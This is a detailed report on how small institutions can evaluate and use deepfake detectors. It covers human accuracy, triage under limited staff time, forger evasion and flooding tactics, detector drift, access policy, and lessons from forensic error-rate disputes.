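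Training helps a little. In the first meta-analysis, people who had help such as feedback or AI support averaged 65% accuracy. In the second, average accuracy was 62% in experiments designed to improve detection. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge videos with sound, gave them corrective feedback and tested them again. On one of the two video collections, accuracy rose from 63% to 68%. Participants' confidence was still about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

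These averages combine easy and hard material. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the human observers recognised 80% of the portraits made with ChatGPT and 89% of those made with Google's Imagen 3. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 lay people on the kind of pictures submitted in small civil disputes, such as damaged parcels, spoiled food and dented cars. They paired 200 authentic photographs with 1,200 synthetic versions from six generators. Overall accuracy was 65%, but on the two best generators it was 48.5% and 51%, no better than guessing. The second study is the better guide for a small claims court, which is more likely to see a photograph of a cracked phone than a studio portrait.

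Many participants in such experiments also decide very quickly. In an online test of hard images (Pavão, 2025, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*), 165 users averaged 54% and took about seven seconds per image. An examiner with three hours can also gather outside evidence, which is what makes the check worthwhile.

The complaints office can estimate what would happen if its staff skipped that evidence. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants caught 282 of 390 deepfake videos (72%) and wrongly called 82 of 390 authentic ones fake (21%), and they were almost equally confident in both kinds of judgment. Suppose the office's staff did equally well on its recordings and made their mistakes independently of the detector. They would confirm about 23 of the month's 67 flags, 13 of them on deepfakes and 10 on authentic recordings. Only 56% of the confirmed flags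 would be correct, and about ten honest people a month would have their recordings wrongly called fake by both the detector and a staff member.

Asking several colleagues to watch the same clip helps only partly. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, collected ten judgments from crowd workers on each of 96 videos. The workers rarely called an authentic video manipulated but missed many manipulations. Combining the ten judgments made the results steadier but could not catch the fakes that most workers had missed.

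### Reviewers who see the verdict first

An examiner who checks a flag already knows the detector's result, which can affect the check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured this effect on general questions, not deepfakes, using 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 items the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. People who directly saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

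The same thing can happen with deepfakes. Soprano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a detection model's predictions did better overall, but misleading predictions pushed some of them to the wrong answer. Journalists may also rely too much on a tool, as in the Mississippi experiment described earlier, in which 24 US journalists role-played verifying videos for breaking news stories using a detector built for reporters (University of Mississippi, *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*, 2024). With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence of how the problem arises in a newsroom than of how often it does.

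Reviewers can also reject a correct verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to tell lies from truthful statements with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time because they overruled the model too often. With a poor model, they reached 57%, not significantly better than the model alone. The paper also cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which working with AI tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

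A person with a detector may do better or worse than either alone, depending partly on which of them is better at the task. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review of 40 studies, people detected deepfakes better than AI models in some studies and worse in others. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, found that people beat an algorithm on videos but struggled on still faces. An office can find out which is better on its own material by having its examiners judge the recordings it collected to test the detector, without seeing any scores.

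The office gains most from a reviewer whose mistakes differ from the detector's. Tan and colleagues also gave their pictures to four general AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None misjudged a real photograph, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator. Their mistakes were largely unrelated to those of the human participants but strongly correlated with one another, so a second person would probably add more than a second AI model. Newer models may catch more, since the best models outperformed the young adults in the study of portraits, which came out two months later.

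The examiner can keep the two judgments independent by writing down a view of the recording before seeing the score. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), combining independent human and AI judgments gives better accuracy than using the AI's answer as advice. The examiner will still guess that a recording in the review queue has a flag. To prevent that, the office could mix in some cleared recordings, which would also help it estimate how many fakes the detector misses. But even five a month would take 15 hours, and at the stricter threshold the office has only about five hours to spare.

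### What fact-checkers report about the tools

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents about the automated tools they use. Several ran suspicious files through Hive and other detectors. The interviews are few and date from mid-2024, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

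Cost mattered most to people in places with fewer resources. A Nigerian journalist could not afford the premium features of tools that pick out claims in live debates and used free ones instead. A Polish fact-checker avoided paid AI-recognition tools because readers could not use them to repeat the check. An office that has to justify its decisions to the public might have the same concern. A free tool with a high false-positive rate can still take up a lot of staff time. At three hours a check, every extra 1% of authentic recordings that the detector flags adds about 29 staff hours a month to the complaints office's work.

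Participants who worked in languages other than English reported that many tools were unreliable, and the Nigerian journalist found that most could not handle African accents. Two participants had noticed that deepfakes in their languages were cruder and easier to spot. That was in 2024, and better generators may since have removed this advantage.

The scores were a third source of trouble. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one Polish participant asked. Another would have trusted a tool less if it gave only a percentage without explaining why the result was uncertain. An Indian fact-checker described being about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated and becoming more confident when the tool agreed. If the tool reacted to the same oddities the fact-checker had noticed, this was the double counting described earlier.

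Participants wanted a tool that pointed to the evidence, such as the second of video in which the lips move wrongly. An examiner could go straight to that moment and show it to readers. But such explanations may also mislead. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations made lay people more likely to rely on an AI system when it was wrong.

WITNESS's TRIED benchmark covers many of the same complaints. It has six elements: performance on real-world files, clear explanation of results, accessibility to the intended users, fairness across languages and groups of people, durability through regular testing and updates, and fit with other verification methods. Each element comes with questions for developers, such as whether someone with basic technical skills can interpret the results, or whether the company will withdraw the tool if it stops updating it. A small office could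 usefully ask a vendor these questions, but the answers won't give it an error rate, so it still has to run its own test. anlen and Wojciak also recommend measuring how long a tool takes to give a result and comparing human-assisted checks with fully automated ones. An office needs this information to plan its hours.

### Experts on call

An office without a specialist can sometimes get help from WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which started in March 2023 and also takes files from human rights groups. Unpaid forensic teams run the file through their own detection models and interpret the results. WITNESS then explains in plain language what the experts did, what they found and what limited the analysis.

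Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images 5%, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. Some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, including metadata analysis and tracing related accounts. These figures would be too pessimistic for an ordinary inbox, but they suggest that some of an office's disputed recordings will stay unresolved even after experts have examined them.

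In one case, pro-Russian accounts circulated a picture of a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs, claiming that he was making a Nazi salute and using it to link the Ukrainian army to Nazism. The experts' detection tools disagreed about whether AI had altered the picture. The teams then traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style and used other image-analysis software, and concluded that the picture was authentic. The accusation was still false, because the soldier was balancing on his prosthetic limbs, according to the headline of an Associated Press fact-check that anlen and Wojciak cite. An office that used only one detector could have called a real photograph fake, or cleared it and seemed to confirm the accusation.

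Experts can also correct a flag that is technically right but misleading. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video as AI when it was presented as evidence in a legal case against protesters. The video had blurred sections and a red circle marking a key area, and *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that experts explained these features as ordinary editing. In other cases, experts who did not know the local language had no way to spot the tools' mistakes.

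WITNESS promises "timely" analysis on its *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* page but does not commit to a number of hours or days, so a court with a hearing on Thursday cannot count on having the analysis by then.

### When there are too few hours

An office short of staff time can screen fewer recordings with the detector. If the complaints office screened 600 of its 1,000 recordings, chosen at random, it would get about 40 flags and could check them all, but it would find only about 11 deepfakes. It would do better to choose by subject. Suppose 500 of the recordings concern candidates or voting procedures, and these include 18 of the 20 deepfakes. The detector would again raise about 40 flags, and the staff would find 16 deepfakes. But nobody would check the other recordings, so an office that chose its subjects badly would not find out what it missed.

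Another option is to check the flags with the most serious consequences first. An examiner can multiply the probability that a recording is fake by the harm it would do, then consider how soon a decision is due. A recording with a 20% chance of being fake that could mislead a whole district about polling day should come before one with a 60% chance of being a fake insult between neighbours. The examiner also needs to weigh the harm of delaying authentic recordings, because some of the people waiting have much more to lose than others. With this approach, minor complaints may never be checked, and staff may underestimate the harm to people they know little about.

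Several institutions could share an examiner. Together, two offices like this one would be short 162 hours a month, about one full-time post. In September 2026, WITNESS launched its first regional Force, a group of local fact-checkers and forensic experts in Brazil, ahead of the October elections, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. Sharing works less well if all the partners need the examiner in the same week, as election offices do. The partners also need permission to pass recordings to one another, and an examiner's habitual mistakes would affect every partner's results.

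Referring cases to outside experts costs little and can bring in skills that no small office could afford. It suits a few difficult and important recordings, not 27 leftover flags a month. The office also gives up control over the deadline, has to send private material elsewhere, and often can't be sure of getting a conclusive answer.

The office can also decide not to use a detector. If its staff spent their 120 hours checking 40 recordings picked at random, they would find any deepfakes in only about half of all months. They would do much better with recordings that someone has disputed. If 40 of those included 12 of the month's deepfakes, the staff would find more than they do by setting the detector to the vendor's threshold and checking flags in order of arrival. But deepfakes that nobody disputes would go unchecked. Staff members might also start uploading files to free online detectors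 on their own, with no agreed threshold and no record of the results.

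## Allowing for people who adapt to the detector

The calculations so far have assumed that people who make or send recordings behave as if the office had no detector. Some of them will find out that it has one and adapt. They can alter a fake so that the detector clears it, get an authentic recording flagged, or send so much material that important recordings wait in the queue.

### How each tactic changes the worked case

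The table shows an average month at the complaints office under each tactic. As before, staff have 120 hours, spend three hours on each flag and check flags in order of arrival.

| Situation | Flags a month | Flags that are correct | Flags left unchecked | Found, of the usual 20 deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 67 | 27% | 27 | 11 |
| Altered fakes cut the true-positive rate to 45% | 58 | 16% | 18 | 6 |
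| Tampering raises the false-positive rate to 10% | 116 | 16% | 76 | 6 |
| Someone sends 1,000 extra authentic recordings | 117 | 15% | 77 | 6 |
| Someone sends 100 extra crude deepfakes | 157 | 69% | 117 | 5 |

When the true-positive rate falls from 90% to 45%, the detector flags nine of the month's 20 deepfakes and clears the other 11. The 49 false alarms remain, so only nine of 58 flags are correct. The staff would have trouble noticing, because a drop of nine flags is close to the normal variation from month to month and their backlog would grow more slowly.

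Doubling the false-positive rate lowers the predictive value as much as halving the detection rate does, because either change halves the likelihood ratio of a flag from 18 to 9. The extra false positives take up far more staff time, though, since 116 flags need 348 hours.

Someone can discredit one authentic recording while barely changing the detector's overall false-positive rate. Suppose ten of the month's 980 authentic recordings embarrass people who can tamper with them, and the detector flags nine of the ten. The office's false-positive rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%. But for recordings of that kind, the detector flags 90% of authentic items and 90% of fakes, so a flag doesn't help the office tell them apart.

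*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes "reversal" attacks. Someone might use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, so that a checker accurately reports that AI modified it. Someone might also generate a near copy of the photograph and use the correct verdict that the copy is AI-generated to dispute the original. The second attack involves no detector error, so no test of error rates would reveal it. Staff can guard against it by checking that the flagged file is the one in dispute.

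In the table, a flood of a thousand extra authentic recordings halves the base rate to 1%, while a flood of a hundred crude fakes raises it to 11%. With the crude fakes, 69% of flags are correct. An office that judged its detector by that percentage would think the month had gone very well, although its staff found fewer than half as many of the usual deepfakes.

### Floods in practice

Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* that generating a fake takes fewer resources than thoroughly authenticating a recording. At least one operation has tried to exploit that difference. In *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) analysed 221 emails that 20 newsrooms and fact-checking groups had received since August 2023. The senders posed as concerned citizens and asked recipients to verify fabricated pro-Russian stories. Fake accounts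 on X made similar requests to more than 800 organisations.

The researchers concluded that the operation aimed to use up fact-checkers' time and to spread its claims through their debunks. When a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV explained to one sender what was wrong with the stories, the sender asked whether many people could see the journalist's work.

The researchers collected an average of 11 emails per organisation. Even if each took three hours to check, that would be 33 hours over several months. The total could be higher, because organisations may not have kept every email and most emails contained several links. The volume has since grown. In the third report of its *Operation Overload* series, the Finnish research group CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 fabricated items since September 2024, many of them AI-generated.

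The operation was still active in August 2026. *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, by Nazari and Smirnova, reports at least six fabricated news videos about the Swedish election in one day. The operation also sent the videos to the Danish fact-checkers TjekDet. Nazari and Smirnova's organisations warned Swedish civil society groups not to waste time checking them.

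Small groups have found a defence that takes little time. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in Southeast Europe at first took some of the emails for honest inquiries. They then warned one another, learned to recognise the repetitive wording and stopped investigating each message. At the complaints office, staff who recognised the 100 crude fakes as one campaign could check three of them and close the rest, which would take nine hours instead of about 270. But they might also dismiss a sincere complaint that looked like part of the campaign.

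### Ordinary drift

A detector can get worse even if nobody is trying to beat it, simply because people start using new generators.

Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) measured this drift at the Alan Turing Institute in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*. They trained a detector on a collection of webcam-style videos released in August 2024. It caught 98.7% of the fakes in that collection but only 64.2% of those in a successor from April 2025, which were made with different programs. The false-positive rate rose from 2.7% to 4.2%. At a 2% base rate, the predictive value would fall from about 43% to 24%.

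About half of the newer fakes were "avatars", videos made from a single still image, and the older collection contained none. The detector therefore had to handle a new type of fake as well as newer versions of familiar ones.

Retraining on the newer collection raised the detection rate there to 99.2%, but the retrained detector wrongly flagged 24% of the authentic videos in the older collection. An update that corrects for drift may therefore produce many more false alarms on material unlike the vendor's latest examples.

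*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) models how quickly a detector decays if nobody updates it:

AUC after k more generators = 0.5 + T × dᵏ

Here T is the detector's advantage over guessing on the next generator, and d is the fraction of that advantage that survives each further step. In the paper's setup, even the best training method produced detectors that did no better than guessing within three steps. Each step is a new generator, so an office can't use the formula to work out how many months its detector will stay better than guessing.

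The age of a generator is also a poor guide to whether a detector's scores can be trusted. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested a detector on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. The detector's scores were less trustworthy on newer generators, but only where it was also worse at telling real from fake. On face swaps, which it handled well, its scores stayed fairly well calibrated for generators from 2016 to 2023. Twenty-one generators are too few to rule out a small effect of age. Still, an office has more reason to retest when a new kind of fake starts circulating than when a familiar tool gets a new version.

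The way a file is passed along can reduce a detector's accuracy as much as deliberate evasion can. In one benchmark that Jia and colleagues report, a detector called DRCT was right on 89.6% of images overall but only 64.3% of those that someone had copied back into digital form. If an office's detector passes such a fake as real, the office can't tell from the file whether the sender meant to beat the detector or just passed on a poor copy.

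### Deliberate evasion

In a 2020 study, Carlini and Farid used small, deliberate changes to images to cut one detector's AUC from 0.95 to nearly zero when they knew how it worked, and to 0.22 when they did not.

Recent detectors remain vulnerable to deliberately altered images. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) altered 24,000 images to mislead one group of detectors, then tested the images on nine others. At the middle of three alteration strengths, the AUC of those nine fell by between 13% and 81%. The AUC of the detector that had performed best on unaltered images fell from 93% to 34%. An AUC below 50% means the detector tends to score real images as more suspicious than fakes.

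If the complaints office's detector caught 45% of fakes instead of 90%, with the same false alarm rate, its AUC would fall from 98% to about 86% on the bell-curve assumptions used earlier. That is a relative loss of 12%, slightly less than the smallest loss among the nine detectors, so the 45% in the table is not a worst case.

The comparison probably exaggerates what an ordinary forger could achieve. Eddoubi and colleagues altered the real images as well as the fakes, while most authentic recordings reach an office unaltered. They also saved the images without the compression that messaging apps apply, and that compression can weaken such alterations. The stronger alterations visibly degraded the pictures. The study did not cover sound.

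Vendors can make detectors harder to fool by training them on altered images, which cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2% in Microsoft's experiments. Young and colleagues expect this to stop less sophisticated attackers. They estimate that a good proprietary detector might be about 95% accurate, but only on files that come from known generators and haven't been manipulated to fool it. They also warn that the fakes missed by the best detectors can do the most harm, because people trust those detectors most.

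### Choosing a threshold when forgers can respond

An institution usually buys a tool and sets a threshold before the forger acts, and it may publish both so that people know how it will treat their recordings. A forger with access to the same tool can then test several versions of a fake and send one that scores below the threshold. The true-positive rate against that forger is close to zero, whatever rate the institution measured in its own test.

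Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, calculate that a forger who can query a 99.9% accurate detector without limit needs about 1,000 versions, on average, to get one through. For a detector that catches 90% of fakes, the average would be ten. Both averages assume that each version has an independent chance of passing. A forger might need more attempts if the versions are slight variations on one file, since these tend to get similar scores, or fewer if the forger can see the scores and learn from each failure.

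Game theorists call a contest in which one side commits first and the other responds a Stackelberg game. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, use one to set alarm thresholds for systems such as water networks. The attacker knows the threshold and strikes when an undetected attack will do the most damage. The defender's loss is:

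loss = cost of a check × false-positive rate × number of time steps + damage before detection

In their simulations, thresholds that changed over time gave lower losses than a fixed one, even with a penalty for each change. The best thresholds made the detector more sensitive at critical times and less sensitive at others. An election office could do something similar in the last days of a campaign by lowering its threshold for recordings about voting procedures and raising it for everything else, so that staff still have time to review every flag.

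*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) finds that a defender who faces an adaptive attacker has to randomise. An attacker can stay just under a fixed threshold, but can't be sure which threshold to stay under if the defender picks at random among several. A public office would struggle to justify randomising, because two complainants with the same score could get different treatment.

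Examining some cleared recordings at random has a similar effect and doesn't accuse anyone. If the office checked five of the roughly 930 recordings it clears each month, a cleared forgery would have only about a 0.5% chance of being checked. If the office drew the five from, say, 50 cleared recordings that could affect the vote, the chance would be 10%.

An office with determined opponents should also decide whether to use a detector based on its error rates under attack. In the worked case, the detector was worth using only if a miss was more than 2.7 times as bad as a false positive. If forgers halve the true-positive rate, that threshold doubles to 5.4, so a staff member who would accept five wrongly flagged recordings to stop one fake should oppose using it.

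Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive and the office uses the best threshold for that ratio, which catches 82% of ordinary deepfakes. Compared with having no detector, this avoids harm equivalent to about 142 false positives a month. If the same alterations lowered the scores of the fakes, the detector would catch about 31% of them and avoid the equivalent of only 40 false positives. Recalculating the best threshold for the altered fakes would add just two or three to that figure.

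Many people who forward a fake have no interest in beating a detector, and an office that mostly receives these fakes can use the rates it measured. The lower rate matters most when someone gains directly from the detector clearing a file, such as a fraudster applying for a loan or a party submitting a recording to a court.

### Who should have access to detectors

A free online detector helps a small newsroom and also lets a forger test a fake before sending it. Leibowicz and colleagues call this the detection dilemma. They explored it in workshops with ten people from media, technology companies and human rights work, and ranked detectors by how exposed they are to opponents. From most to least exposed, the detectors are trained models that anyone can download and run, services that anyone can query, services that vet their users, and private detectors that outsiders don't know about.

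The argument for open access to detectors is partly about fairness. If access depends on an organisation that vets users, institutions in poorer countries may get no detector because nobody funds such an organisation there. Too much secrecy also slows research and keeps most defenders from getting the latest improvements. The argument against open access is that it may leave everyone with detectors that don't work, which Leibowicz and colleagues consider plausible. A provider that controls access can limit queries, notice suspicious use and close accounts.

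Leibowicz and colleagues favour a compromise in which a few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, mainly on content that could affect millions of people. Civil society groups would vet and train other users, give them weaker versions, and refer the most harmful cases for checking with the stronger tools. Under this plan, a local court or lender would normally get a weaker detector.

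Young and colleagues recommend giving trusted partners a limited number of queries and no confidence scores. A score gives an opponent much more information for imitating the detector than a "fake" or "real" label does. Allowing only known customers to use the detector also stops someone from getting around the query limit with several accounts.

If the scores were hidden, an honest office could not correct the vendor's threshold with its own recordings or set up an inconclusive band. Staff would have to treat every flag as equally strong. They could not check the highest scores first, which in the worked case raises the number of deepfakes found in 120 hours from 11 to 17.

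A vendor could reduce this problem by reporting results in three or four broad bands, which reveal much less than a percentage does. It could also set a separate threshold for each partner, using authentic recordings that the partner supplies. The Microsoft report offers a precedent, since it advises against showing the public weak evidence about a file's origin but would let forensic investigators see it.

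Restricting access also gives only partial protection. Eddoubi and colleagues found that alterations designed for one group of detectors also worked on others, so a forger who practises on free tools may still fool a restricted one. However, the drop in accuracy varied widely, and a restricted detector might keep most of its accuracy. It is more certain that restrictions harm the institutions they exclude. This favours giving vetted small institutions access that limits their queries but still shows them banded scores.

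Watermark checkers face the same dilemma. The Microsoft report advises companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks in each file, before they open a checker to the public. Google's SynthID checker is already open to the public. Forgers can use a public checker to test whether they have removed the mark, so a negative result is especially weak evidence about a file from a determined forger.

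### What a small institution can do

The monthly test on authentic recordings won't reveal a fall in the true-positive rate. To check for one, the office could run 20 fakes from current generators through the detector every few months. The detector will catch 14 or fewer about 1% of the time if the rate is still 90%, and more than 99% of the time if it has fallen to 45%. Fakes that staff make themselves reveal drift but not evasion, because nobody has altered them to fool the detector. To look for evasion, staff can record whether the detector had cleared each deepfake that they later confirm by other means, such as a forger's admission. If the number it had cleared rises, the office should stop treating clear results as reassuring.

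Evidence from outside the file is the best protection, because a forger can't change it by altering the recording. Leibowicz and colleagues mention footage from another angle, the older speech the words were taken from, and proof that a candidate was out of the country at the time. An office can also ask for the original device or the phone company's record of a call. A second detector is a much weaker check against a forger trying to evade detection, since the same alteration may fool both.

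Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake. Microsoft co-founded the group that sets the main standard for such signatures, so it has an interest in their success. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack a signature until the standard spreads. A valid signature also doesn't prove the content is true. Offices should use signatures when they are available but shouldn't treat a missing one as evidence of forgery.

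An office can also make it harder for forgers to learn from its decisions. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that opponents learn the most about what a detector can catch when a particular file is labelled or removed immediately. They learn less if the response comes later and doesn't identify the file. The office can therefore keep the score, the tool's name and the details of the analysis private until a case closes. Meanwhile, staff can ask the sender for the original file without mentioning the detector's flag.

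Secrecy also has drawbacks. People may not believe a finding that comes without reasons, and a wrongly accused complainant needs to know enough to respond. If the office acts against someone because of a detector's result, it should tell that person the result, even if this helps a forger. A court can keep even less secret, because each party must be able to challenge the evidence against it.

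## Reporting a result: lessons from the forensic-science dispute over error rates

An office that acts on a detector's result has to describe that result to people who may want to challenge it, such as a complainant, a candidate or a judge. Forensic scientists in the United States have argued since 2009 about how to describe matches between fingerprints, hairs or bullets. Many examiners used to claim near-certainty without having measured how often they were wrong. An office does much the same when it repeats a vendor's accuracy figure without measuring the detector's errors itself.

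### From near-certainty to measured error rates

Forensic examiners often compare two patterns, such as the marks on a cartridge case from a crime scene and the marks on one fired from a suspect's gun. Some told juries that they were "100 percent certain" of a match or that their error rate was "essentially zero", according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

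In 2002 the FBI used DNA testing to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched under the microscope and found that 11% of them came from different people. A later review found that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where hair evidence counted against a defendant at trial.

In 2009 the US National Research Council concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence, including bitemark and firearms evidence, "without any meaningful scientific validation". In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more scientists could do. PCAST replied that courts needed measured error rates, and it separated two questions that examiners had tended to treat as one.

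A method has foundational validity if several groups have tested it on items whose true source they knew and found that each examiner gets the same answer on repeat tests, different examiners agree, and the error rate is low enough for the intended use. Validity as applied concerns a particular case. The examiner must be able to use the method, must have used it properly, and must not claim more than the tests support. If a method has a false-positive rate of 1 in 50, for example, an expert shouldn't imply that it does better. PCAST held that experience, certificates and agreement among colleagues can't replace these tests.

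A detector could have foundational validity but lack validity as applied. Several research groups might show that a tool works well on English-language video, but that would not validate it for a compressed voicemail in Khmer. The local test described earlier, on authentic recordings received by the usual route, provides most of the evidence an office needs for validity as applied. It can't establish foundational validity, which takes more than one research group and more fakes than a small office can collect.

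PCAST lets scientists validate "objective" methods, which follow fixed steps with little human judgment, by checking each step separately, as they do with simple DNA samples. Nobody can do this with a neural network, so a detector does not qualify even though it is software. The better model is the "black-box" study that PCAST requires for subjective methods, in which researchers test the method on many items with known answers and count the mistakes.

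### The firearms figures

In 2016 PCAST found only one appropriately designed black-box study of firearms examiners, which researchers at the Ames Laboratory had published in 2014. For-Sci-Law (2016), a blog on forensic science and law, describes the design. Each examiner made 15 comparisons between a questioned cartridge case and three cases from a known gun. The known gun had fired the questioned case in five of the comparisons, and a different gun had fired it in the other ten. Of the 284 examiners who enrolled, 218 sent in answers.

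| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The 22 identifications in the second row are false positives, because in each one an examiner linked a cartridge case to a gun that had not fired it. The false-positive rate depends on how we count the 735 inconclusive answers.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
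|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 35% |

The Ames researchers reported the first figure. PCAST used the second, 1 in 66, and calculated that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46, given sampling error. PCAST wanted the error rate among conclusive answers because a jury hears an identification only when the examiner has reached a conclusion.

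All three rates may be too low for ordinary casework. The examiners knew they were being tested, and nearly a quarter of those who enrolled never sent in answers. If the weaker examiners dropped out, the results would make the profession look more accurate than it is. Most examiners made no false identifications, and five of the 218 made 20 of the 22, so the 1% rate describes hardly any individual examiner.

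### Whether an inconclusive answer is an error

Examiners' organisations argue that an "inconclusive" answer is not an error. It doesn't link anyone to a gun, and worn or faint marks may not justify any other answer. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to eliminate a gun when its general features, such as calibre, agree with the evidence, so their examiners can't give the correct answer for many pairs that came from different guns.

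The same organisations objected to PCAST leaving out evidence. The *Response to the PCAST Call for Additional References* from the Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee of OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, cites two "within-set" studies with 1,037 different-source comparisons and no false identifications. Taken at face value, that result would put the false-positive rate below about 0.3%. PCAST set such studies aside because each examiner sorts a batch of items, so one answer can reveal another, which doesn't happen in casework. Another response from the examiners' side, hosted by the Department of Justice, objects that PCAST discounted eight of nine validation studies and miscounted responses in four.

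The Department of Justice later called several of PCAST's claims "fundamentally erroneous". It rejected the idea that only black-box studies of PCAST's preferred design can establish an error rate. PCAST had already replied to earlier criticism in an addendum approved in January 2017, which kept its demand for empirical tests (PCAST, 2017). PCAST had originally found that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because one good study was not enough (reproduced in Forensic Resources' *PCAST Report*). It left courts to decide whether to admit such evidence, but said that if they did, juries should hear the error rates.

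In *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (2020), the statisticians Heike Hofmann, Alicia Carriquiry and Susan VanderPlas compared several studies and found that in some regions examiners gave far more inconclusive answers for items from different sources than for items from the same source. The Ames study has this pattern, with 34% inconclusive for different guns and 1% for the same gun. An inconclusive answer was therefore about 33 times as likely when the guns were different. A jury that takes "inconclusive" as neutral would ignore evidence that favours the defendant.

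Alan Dorfman and Richard Valliant, in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (2022), argue that none of the three rates can be trusted as it stands. Examiners are not penalized for inconclusive answers in a test, but the same examiners might make definite calls in real cases, so the test may miss errors that would occur in casework. Dorfman and Valliant conclude that existing studies can at most put bounds on the error rate, and that these bounds are much higher than the published figures. Better estimates would require objective measurements or test items included in ordinary casework without the examiners' knowledge.

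This last argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on whether "inconclusive" should count as an error. It explains why a low error rate in a test with many inconclusives gives little reassurance about an examiner who rarely gives that answer at work.

### Detectors that often return "uncertain"

Suppose the complaints office tries a second tool, which can return "uncertain", on 300 authentic recordings and 100 known deepfakes.

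| | Flag | Uncertain | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 authentic recordings | 3 | 90 | 207 |
| 100 deepfakes | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The vendor could advertise a false-positive rate of 1%. Leaving out the uncertain results makes it 1.4%, and counting them as errors makes it 31%. The right rate for the office depends on what it does when the tool returns "uncertain".

In an average month with 20 deepfakes among 1,000 recordings, the tool would flag about 22 recordings, 12 of them correctly, and return "uncertain" on 300. If the staff treat those 300 as clear, the 1% rate is the right one, but the office will miss eight of the 20 deepfakes. If they treat them as suspect, they will have about 322 recordings to check, which would take 966 hours at three hours each. The 31% rate is the right one for a court that disregards any recording the tool is "uncertain" about.

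An office can avoid the argument by publishing all six counts. Readers can then calculate that this tool is 60 times as likely to flag a deepfake as an authentic recording, and that it is equally likely to answer "uncertain" for both, so that answer doesn't help tell them apart. If only three of the 100 deepfakes had produced "uncertain", that answer would be ten times as likely for an authentic recording, and staff would be wrong to treat it as a sign of a deepfake.

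Dorfman and Valliant's warning applies here in a different form, because the software treats test files and real cases alike but the people using it may not. An examiner who gets "uncertain" on an important recording may crop it, convert it or upload it again until the tool gives a definite answer. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms* warns that detection tools may give inconsistent results on the same content. If each run on an authentic recording had an independent 5% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in three runs would be about 14%. A test in which staff ran each file once would then have understated the risk by almost two-thirds. The office should either run each file the same number of times as in its test or report every run.

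### Stating the evidence and leaving the odds to others

A measured error rate still doesn't give the probability that a particular recording is fake. European forensic laboratories address this with evaluative reporting, set out in a 2015 guideline from their network, ENFSI. The examiner reports only the likelihood ratio of the finding under two competing propositions. The judge or editor estimates the prior odds from everything else in the case and combines them with that ratio.

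This division gives each person the part they can judge. In the dispute over the threatening voicemail, the examiner knows how often the detector flags genuine voicemails. The judge has heard the tenant and the landlord and seen their other messages. If the examiner reported a final probability that the voicemail is fake, that number would have to include the examiner's own guess about whether the tenant is a forger. The judge might then count the same suspicion twice.

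The propositions have to cover what may have happened. "The landlord left this message" and "someone cloned the landlord's voice" leave out the possibility that the tenant spliced together genuine phrases from several calls. If the office tested its detector only on cloned voices, it has no likelihood ratio for a splice and should state that in its report.

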